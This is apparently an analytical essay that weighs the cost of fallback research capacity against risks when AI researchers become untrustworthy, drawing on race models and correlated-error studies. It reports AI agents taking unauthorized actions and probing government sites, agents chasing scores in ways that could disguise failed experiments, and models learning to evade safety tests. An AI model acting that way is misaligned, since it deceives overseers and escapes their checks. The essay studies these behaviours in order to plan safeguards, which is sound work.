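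A real reserve might not show up as idle. If the reserved chips ran interruptible capability experiments until the developer needed them, a breakdown like this would list them under capability research. So a company's idle share, whether 7% or almost nothing, doesn't show whether it has a good reserve. To find out, an auditor would need to know which jobs the company could stop, how quickly, and who could then use the chips.

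### Where will AI labour go?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, expects companies to divide human-level AI researchers between alignment and other work much as they divide human researchers now. Dickens notes that the companies already employ many people but assign only a small share of them to alignment. He argues that if it made sense to put most AI researchers on alignment, it would make sense to do the same with people today. The companies say competition prevents this, and Dickens expects them to say the same once they have human-level AI, because the leader will still have a rival only a few months behind.

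A company might argue that present models are not very dangerous, so it can focus on capability research now and switch to safety when the danger is greater. Dickens accepts that an ideal company might do this, but sees little reason to expect it of real companies, given how they already behave. That seems a fair default, though a promise to change priorities later is more credible from a company that has already made some smaller sacrifice for safety.

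Anthropic's July figures offer an early test. On the likelier reading of the 12%, safety's share of compute was twice as high within AI-run research as in research overall, so the company had not just applied its overall split to AI-run research. But the other 88% went to work that it did not count as safety, which fits Dickens's broader prediction that most AI labour will go elsewhere. The higher share might also arise because people still led the largest training runs, which would use a great deal of compute outside AI-run research and lower safety's share there.

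The comparison between people and AI systems is also imperfect, because many alignment researchers chose the field and might leave if their employer moved them to capability research, while AI agents will work on whatever the company assigns. This makes it much easier for the company to move a large amount of labour into or out of alignment at short notice.

Even if the split stayed the same, cheap AI labour might help alignment research more than capability research. In Greenblatt's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so five times as much labour with the same compute makes progress about 2.4 times as fast. If alignment research depends more on labour, with an exponent of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for compute, the same increase would make it 3.3 times as fast. No one has measured the labour exponent for alignment, but Anthropic's remark that safety research needs less compute is some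 evidence for a higher one. Alignment would also lose more if the developer withdrew its AI researchers. Cutting labour to a quarter would leave alignment research at 35% of its former pace, compared with 47% under the original exponent.

Compute may still limit how much of this the developer can use. Tadepalli points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that compute is of little use unless they have ideas worth testing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that making research labour about five times as fast would only double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic has suggested that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold, about ten times what it was then seeing, which Redwood Research finds far too pessimistic. On either view, a company with plenty of AI labour will have more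 good experiments than it has the chips to run.

Some evidence suggests that compute will not be a near-term limit. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, as You found, so METR's finding is little evidence of what cheap labour could achieve with a fixed number of chips. If chips remain scarce, Dickens's prediction should be tested against how developers allocate chips as well as researchers. A developer could assign most of its agents to alignment but use most of its chips for capability research, leaving the alignment agents waiting for compute.

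## When is fallback capacity worth its price?

Fallback capacity works like insurance: the developer pays for it every year and benefits mainly in a year when something goes wrong. It is worth keeping if

$$q \times r \times L > c$$

where $q$ is the yearly chance that the developer must stop trusting its AI researchers, $r$ is the chance that the fallback then works, $L$ is the loss that a working fallback would avert, and $c$ is the carrying cost. Take the $1 billion a year from the earlier cost example, with $q$ at 2% and $r$ at 50%. The reserve then has a 1% chance each year of averting the loss, so it pays if $L$ is more than $100 billion. A developer that bears only a third of the loss, while the rest falls on other companies and the public, would keep the reserve only if the total loss exceeded $300 billion.

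These numbers are illustrations. Published prices give $c$ to within a factor of two or three, but nobody can estimate the other three inputs that well. Since the inputs multiply, an error in one changes the answer by the same factor. If $q$ is 0.2%, the loss has to exceed $1 trillion, and if $q$ is 20%, $10 billion is enough. The condition is also slightly too strict. Most people who insure their houses pay more than the average payout because they couldn't afford the loss, and a company that might not survive losing its AI researchers has the same reason to pay a little more than the condition allows.

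### How likely is the loss, and how large?

No developer is known to have given up on its AI researchers altogether, so there are no past cases from which to estimate $q$. The closest events are the training pauses of 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported in September that OpenAI had paused for the second time in three months and expected to "hit pause" again. Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. If OpenAI kept pausing twice a quarter, a $q$ of 2% would mean that about one pause in 400 ended with the company unable to trust its AI researchers, and a $q$ of 20% would mean about one in 40.

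The faults behind these pauses were milder than the kind that calls for fallback capacity. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the July incident, concluded that the agents were chasing a better score and weren't pursuing a longer-term scheme. Still, an AI that chases scores when doing research may make a failed experiment look like a success. Developers can also misjudge their own risk. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

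The size of $L$ depends on whose losses count. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hope to be worth roughly $1 trillion each when they go public, so a $100 billion loss to the developer alone would be a tenth of its value. Months without alignment research could cost the developer that much if it also had to stop releasing models. The cost would be far lower if it could keep selling its existing ones.

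For the public, the threshold is very low. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. For a population of about 340 million, $L$ passes $100 billion once a working fallback would lower each person's risk of death by about one in 34,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates that even if the risk of extinction were only 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. Both calculations concern safety spending in general, and a large $L$ doesn't justify a reserve that wouldn't work. Jones finds that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it.

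### When the fallback has the same fault

A parallel AI system is no help if it has the fault that made the developer abandon the main one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two models fail together:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' chances of failing, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each has a 2% chance of a serious hidden fault. With no correlation, the parallel system would be sound in 98% of the cases where the main one was faulty. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be sound in only 69%. If the people and chips it needs are ready 70% of the time, $r$ comes to 48%, close to the 50% assumed above.

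A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable guess. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity as well as their answers. Using one method of reading that activity, they found an error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Mixing families barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim (9.8% against 8.9%), and with another method mixed pairs did slightly worse. These models made many mistakes, so much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. Serious hidden faults should be rarer, which makes correlation more important. If each system had a 2% chance of such a fault, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the chance that the parallel system shares the main one's fault from 37% to 27%.

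Other evidence points to a higher correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions. If 0.77 applied to hidden faults, the parallel system would be sound less than a quarter of the time, $r$ would fall to about 16%, and the reserve would be worth its price only if $L$ exceeded about $320 billion.

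Choosing a model from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer that have no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, which is a problem for a developer that wants a fallback good enough to do research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their agents' behaviour partly to the environments they used for reinforcement learning. A fault that comes from a standard training method can appear in every model a developer might switch to.

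*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far alignment techniques share such weaknesses by comparing seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The overlap matters because ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together. The most common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and is vulnerable to five of the conditions: very high or suddenly rising capability, early deception by the model, harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training, tasks that are as hard to judge as to do, and alignment training that carries over badly to new situations. The table shows how many of those five would also threaten a fallback built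 with each of the other techniques.

| Technique used for the fallback | How it works | Weaknesses shared with RLHF, of 5 | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | 5 | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 5 | Yes |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 4 | Unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | Yes |
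| Iterated amplification | People split tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | 1–2 | No |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 0–1 | No |

The ranges cover conditions on which the study's table and text disagree. The study's main finding is that the techniques developers can most easily afford share nearly all their weaknesses, while the two that avoid most of them are expensive. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because each resists most of what defeats the other, though both depend on alignment training carrying over to new situations. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory, and a count of weaknesses doesn't show how likely each one is. They also recommend keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, which is close to recommending a parallel system trained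 differently.

A human team is less likely to share the main system's fault, but it may be too slow. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes human researchers as slow and scarce, and allows that people may be unable to work out how to build a safe superintelligence by themselves. A fallback team has an easier job, since it only has to find out what went wrong and produce an AI researcher it can trust. For a human team, $r$ therefore depends heavily on how long the developer can wait.

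### Relying on AI researchers sooner

A fallback is also useful in years when nothing goes wrong, because a developer can trust AI with research earlier if it can withdraw that trust later. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* warns that misaligned AI researchers would impose "enormous opportunity costs" even in the best case, because developers couldn't trust their best tools. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests trusting AI fully on some tasks while people keep doing others. A developer could hand over the tasks its fallback team can take back, and wait longer to hand over the rest.

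If earlier reliance on AI were worth $400 million a year, the net cost of the reserve would fall to $600 million, and $L$ would need to exceed only $60 billion. But heavier reliance might also raise the chance that something goes wrong. With $L$ at $100 billion, $q$ at 2% and $r$ at 50%, losses despite the fallback average $1 billion a year. If heavier reliance raised $q$ to 3%, they would average $1.5 billion, and the extra $500 million would exceed the $400 million gain.

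### Would the money do more as checks?

The best argument against a reserve is that a developer should instead spend the money on making sure its AI researchers are trustworthy. Anthropic's essay proposes half a dozen largely independent ways of catching a misaligned model, such as examining its internal workings and provoking it into bad behaviour. When a test finds a problem, the developer rewinds part of the training, changes it and tries again. If this works within weeks, $L$ is small, because the developer loses little by waiting. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several, and neither company had to replace its AI researchers. Both companies also put resources into safeguards. After its pause, OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and halts the activity if nobody resolves the alert in time. Anthropic had already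 been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 of them, compared with the 100 researchers in the cost example.

Timing is also a reason to use compute now. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models 18 months of rapid progress in which safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so acquiring it early gives more protection. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the chance to 51%. The percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, but the point about timing is sound. It is a strong argument against keeping chips idle, but a much weaker one against a reserve that runs safety experiments until the developer needs it.

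A weak reserve could even do harm. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that adding guards at nuclear sites might make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, guards may slacken because they expect others to do the job, and overconfident managers may take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated this argument and found that infiltrators did make security worse as the guard force grew, and that slackness added to the problem. Overconfidence did no damage by itself but left the site more exposed to infiltrators. These results depend partly on the assumption that the capacity to vet guards stays fixed as their number rises. A developer would be in much the same position if it added a second powerful AI system without adding people to secure it.

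Supporters of a reserve can reply that checks have limits too. Anthropic's essay concedes that a developer that keeps retraining until a model passes may select one that has learned to evade the tests. With only two or three tests, a few attempts could be enough for this to happen. The essay also predicts that the approach will weaken once AI systems are much better than people at reasoning about safety. If attempts keep failing, the developer is supposed to change its plans, which requires someone other than the suspect AI to do the research.

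AI systems that check other AI systems' work can also miss the same mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a detector trained to find these shared mistakes scored 0.82 on familiar material but only about 0.65 on new datasets. They also cite a study in which a panel of nine leading AI judges was equivalent to about two independent votes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about research findings, since ten papers written by AI systems may all seem to show that a new model is safe, yet rest on one mistaken assumption. Because developers train these systems partly to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss.

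Checks and reserves also depend on each other. The chance $q$ is the chance that a serious fault arises multiplied by the chance that the developer discovers it. If a serious fault has a 4% chance of arising and a 50% chance of being discovered, $q$ is 2%. Checks that found 75% of faults would raise $q$ to 3%, and the reserve would then be worth its price if $L$ exceeded $67 billion instead of $100 billion. A reserve doesn't help with a fault that nobody discovers, so a developer with poor checks should improve them first. Checks also work better with a reserve, because a developer that finds a fault and has no other way to continue will be tempted to explain it away.

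Three measurements would do much to settle the argument. The first is how often the checks catch faults planted by a separate team, including kinds the checks' designers didn't expect. Anthropic's essay proposes exercises like this, but notes that a model passing them is only indirect evidence of safety. The second is how long people take to repair a planted fault without the main AI system. A $1 billion reserve is probably a waste if they can usually do it in a few weeks, but it looks much better if the fault has spoiled months of research or goes back to the model's earliest training. The third is how often the main system and the fallback make the same mistake. The developer could measure this by giving both systems the same research problems, taken from finished projects whose results are known but too recent to be in either system's training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest such problems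 for testing AI researchers. This comparison would also reduce false confidence, because the developer would have measured $r$ instead of assuming it.

### One large reserve or several small ones

A reserve can break even overall and still include a part that costs more than it saves. In the cost example, people and interruptible chips cost $360 million a year and the parallel AI system costs $640 million. Suppose the people and chips alone give an $r$ of 25%, and the parallel system raises it to 50%. With $L$ at $100 billion and $q$ at 2%, the people and chips avert $500 million of losses a year on average, which is more than they cost. The parallel system averts another $500 million but costs $640 million. To be worth adding, it would have to raise $r$ by at least 32 percentage points.

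Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on computer security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, because each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls on AI agents. In the example, the expected loss is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion a year, so the limit is about $740 million and the $1 billion reserve is too big. But the limit may not fit fallback capacity exactly. Researchers can do very little without chips, so the first few million dollars might buy almost no protection and the next few million a great deal.

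Splitting the money among several reserves can help if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer can buy either one large reserve that works half the time or, for the same total price, three small ones that each work 30% of the time. If the small reserves are independent, at least one will work 66% of the time. They lose this advantage if a common cause disables all three in more than about 24% of emergencies.

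Each small reserve has to be able to do the research by itself, so a reserve with only chips or only people would not count. A developer might combine a human team, an older model of its own and an open-weight model from another company, with a few researchers trained to work with each model. This should cost far less than training a new parallel system every year. But all three reserves would need chips, so giving each its own way to take control of some without the main scheduling software may help more than making any of them larger.

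## Why would a race lead developers to cut it?

A developer with no rivals could decide whether to keep a fallback by weighing its cost against the chance of needing it and the loss it would prevent. A developer with rivals also loses some of its lead by holding back chips and researchers. It has less reason to keep the fallback, too, because a catastrophe would hurt every company, whichever one caused it, while the company that finishes first keeps most of the reward. Several economic models predict how developers would respond, but none includes a fallback, so their conclusions about safety in general need some adjustment before they apply to fallbacks.

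### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

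A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures hostility and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, three fully hostile teams race with $\mu$ at 1.5, and no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All three start with complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 0.1/1.5, or 6.7 percentage points. Winning is worth 1 to the team and losing is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.067. The cut also adds 0.1 to the chance of a disaster if the team wins, which happens a third of the time, so the added risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.033. The team makes the cut because the gain is larger than the loss.

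The other two teams reason in the same way, so all three reduce their safety and none gains any ground. They stop at a safety level of 0.5. Winning is then worth only half as much, and a further cut of 0.1 would gain 0.033 and cost 0.033. Each team still wins a third of the time, but the chance of disaster has gone from zero to 50%, and each team's expected payoff has halved. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With $n$ teams, the equilibrium is

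$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

In the formula, a high $\mu$ means that teams differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins. When $\mu$ is close to zero, almost any cut can decide the race, and the teams take no precautions. Safety also falls as the number of teams or their hostility increases. In the example, having five teams instead of three raises the chance of disaster to 70%. Lowering hostility to 0.5 would keep the original three teams completely safe.

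### What rivals know about each other

The outcome changes if the teams know more. Suppose each team knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals'. Strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble, so safety is $x/k$, where $k = en - e + 1$, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is

$$D = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)\,k} & \text{if } \mu < k \\[2ex] \dfrac{k^n}{(n+1)\,\mu^n} & \text{if } \mu \ge k \end{cases}$$

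If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two matters. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to more than $\Delta$ below the leader's. Once the leader's own safety is down to $\Delta/e$, winning on those terms is no longer worth the risk to the second team. The leader therefore settles at $\Delta/e$, again up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is

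$$D = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \text{if } \mu < e \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \dfrac{(\mu - e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\,\mu^n} & \text{if } \mu \ge e \end{cases}$$

The table applies these formulas with $\mu$ at 1.5.

| Teams | Hostility | Disaster: teams know nothing | Disaster: each knows its own capability | Disaster: all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
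| 3 | 1 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 43.8% | 39.8% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, disaster becomes slightly more likely here at full hostility, but less likely at a hostility of 0.5. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With $\mu$ at 4 and hostility at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

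These results assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If their scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. Races are generally more dangerous when $m$ is high. Openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when $m$ is high, because states that discover they are close then drop their precautions to get ahead. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, the switch comes at an $m$ of 6. At that value, a state that gains a lead of 0.1 by cutting its safety by that amount wins about 65% of the time. With less decisive races, openness helps on balance, since a state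 that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

The missile race of the 1950s is an example of harmful secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal without showing it, and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and rushed its own programme. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with its own 40. AI developers publish their models' test scores but disclose little about their unreleased models or safety spending, so each may similarly overestimate what its rivals have built and underestimate how careful they are.

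### Buying speed or safety with compute

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a level that a team simply picks. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead have each developer buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Compute spent on performance raises the buyer's own chance of winning, while compute spent on safety protects a prize that a rival may collect. If $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of compute for each, performance $p$ and safety $s$ are

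$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are $s$, so an $s$ of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. The parameters $A$ and $B$ measure how productive its compute is, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly results improve with extra compute. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

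When developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, for example, the threshold is 1, and a developer that doubles both kinds of compute changes its safety odds, $s$, by a factor of $2^{0.5 - 0.5\theta}$. With $\theta$ at 2, those odds fall by 29% even though the developer uses twice as much compute for safety. With $\theta$ at 0.5, they rise by 19%. Cheaper chips would make a reserve more affordable, but they could still leave developers less safe if safety then failed to keep up with performance. Nobody has measured $\theta$ for real AI systems.

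Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A smaller subsidy can do harm if it goes to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival. The rival may cut back on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the lost safety. The subsidy in the model lowers the price of all the developer's compute, regardless of use. A discount that depends on a promised level of safety might work better, and Jensen and colleagues suggest studying one. They checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of values, which is good evidence that the claims hold within the model but not a proof.

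In both models, developers judge the odds correctly and choose only once. Real developers may also react to being ahead or behind, as the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests.

### How much danger would a developer accept to stay ahead?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the pressure to go fast. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a constant share of their compute for capability research. At full speed this share is 50%, with 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The period then lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

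Going slower adds some risk for each extra month a dangerous system is in use, but it also gives safety research more time. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, so in this scenario delay usually makes the developers safer.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard $H$, where the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$ and $e$ is again the mathematical constant. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers this total by at least

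$$N r + \kappa (N - 1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how strongly a head start affects who wins, and $\pi$ is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize.

The rule comes from comparing what a developer gains by finishing a month earlier with the danger its extra speed adds. Getting its money sooner is worth $r$, and the better chance of the prize is worth $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. The extra danger threatens all $N$ developers equally, but each counts only its own loss, which is one $N$th of the industry's, so the rule multiplies the gain by $N$.

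Gan sets $r$ at 0.25%, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at 0.5. With three developers, the two terms are 0.0075 and 0.075, so an extra month is worthwhile to a racing developer only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Under a common rule, all three slow down together, so none gains on the others and the prize term disappears. Everyone's losses also count. An extra month is then worthwhile for a cut of only 0.0025, a thirty-third as much. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a racing developer would want the month to lower it by about two percentage points, while under a common rule about 0.06 of a point would be enough.

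| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

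The 69 months come from a shared rule that almost stops capability research. The developers still finish because in the model their compute doubles every six months. Few governments or companies would agree to such a rule, so the 12-month version is a better guide to what coordination might achieve. Even that version lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points.

Nearly all the inputs are scenario assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from a worked example. The developers' 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan chose $\kappa$ to make that share the equilibrium. The 7.5% is therefore what competition would have to contribute if the rest of the scenario were right, and nobody has observed it in real companies. The value of $\kappa$ isn't outlandish, since it gives a developer one year ahead of two equal rivals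 a 55% chance of winning, compared with the one-third chance it would have with no lead.

Gan also considers a less dangerous scenario in which full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 1.7%, about seven times the cut a common rule would require. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, so coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 in the more dangerous scenario. If full speed carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no value of $\kappa$ would produce the assumed race, because discounting and the sharing of losses would already push developers beyond a 50% research share.

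### Who bears the danger?

Developers in Gan's model race because they want the prize and ignore the losses their speed imposes on others. Neither reason alone makes them race much. If speed didn't affect who won, they would put 0.33% of their compute into capability research. If they competed for the prize but fully counted the harm their own research added, they would put in 3.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. With both reasons, the chance is 50%, because developers who count only a third of the harm give every advantage of going faster three times as much weight relative to the harm.

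The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on which reason is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the ignored losses closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. In the less dangerous scenario the average is 44%, so ignored losses account for slightly more than half. This matters for the choice of remedy because making a developer pay for the harm it causes would deal with the ignored losses but leave the prize as attractive as before.

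In principle, openness could remove both. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance a frontier they all shared. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish later and less completely, and publishing also helps foreign rivals.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared danger may not restrain developers at all. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI. A catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever deployed first, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with coming second. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter them, and only widens the range of conditions in which they deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

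Tan's result differs from Gan's because the developers in the two models expect different things of their rivals. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead anyway, so waiting doesn't make anyone much safer. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down lowers the total danger and gets part of the benefit. Gan's assumption better suits a decision about a reserve, which a developer makes months or years before any final deployment. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are some evidence against this, although they lasted only weeks and neither company gave up its place at the front.

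In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each side then relies partly on the other's caution and cuts its own. If both sides' precautions matter equally, hostility is complete, and neither side knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. Developers could likewise cut their fallback capacity if they expected a rival's research team to rescue the whole industry.

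### When one developer holds back

Suppose one of Gan's three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the level that the common rule would set. Its rivals slow down a little, cutting theirs from 50% to 35%, because they have one fewer serious competitor. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Similarly, if one developer alone goes down to 10%, it achieves 30% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve for all three.

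A developer that holds back alone still delivers a bit less than a third of the benefit of all three doing so, and its rivals don't speed up to compensate. But by Gan's formulas, it arrives about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff drops by roughly a fifth, even though everyone is more likely to survive, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

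Requiring developers to devote more compute to safety helps, but the race reduces the benefit. Gan calculates that if every developer had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing developers would increase capability research from 50% to the remaining 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, it would be 4.1%. The race also offsets some of the gain from better safety research. If that research produced knowledge 25% faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once developers sped up in response.

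The developers' response to the 25% requirement is probably too strong. They can move that much compute into research only by leaving none for customers, which they do because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoff. A real company would have less compute to move, because it is unlikely to give up all its customer revenue.

Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, or at whatever level a requirement sets, so the model explains why developers go too fast but doesn't show them cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues do find that developers cut safety, in models where developers choose their own safety levels. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where companies divide a fixed budget between speed and safety. They also find that splitting the industry's resources among more companies shifts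 spending towards speed.

### What happens to a reserve?

A reserve lowers risk only when the developer uses it, whereas ordinary precautions, such as testing a model before release, lower it every time. Armstrong and colleagues' model can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that each unit of speed given up for ordinary precautions reduces the chance of disaster by 1, and each unit given up for a reserve reduces it by $\lambda$. Three hostile teams stop cutting ordinary precautions at a safety level of 0.5, where cutting another unit would bring a team a gain of 1/3 and a loss of 1/3. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, cutting a unit of the reserve also brings a gain of 1/3, but a loss of only 1/6. The team therefore drops the whole reserve before it makes its last cuts to ordinary precautions.

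If $\lambda$ is above 1, the order reverses and developers cut the reserve last. A race therefore eliminates reserves that slow developers too much for the protection they give, but not every reserve. In the earlier insurance example, the reserve had only a 1% chance each year of averting the loss, so developers would keep it only if it slowed them very little.

Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of how much a reserve slows a developer down. If a developer takes 5% of its total compute away from capability research and leaves it idle, it finishes about 0.6 months later, and its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 32.3%. If the chips instead run interruptible research and keep 80% of their value, the delay is about three days and the chance falls to 33.1%. The race therefore gives a developer a strong reason, besides saving money, to run interruptible work on the chips rather than leave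 them idle.

Even a three-day delay may be expensive. For a developer worth $1 trillion, under Gan's assumptions about the prize, a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of winning costs about $3 billion. That is several times the value of the useful computing that the interruptible reserve in the cost example would lose over the same 18 months. The delay also makes a catastrophe a little less likely, and at Gan's equilibrium this benefit cancels out the loss. But a developer that thought the danger was small would mainly count the $3 billion loss. It could also get the benefit of going slower without keeping a reserve.

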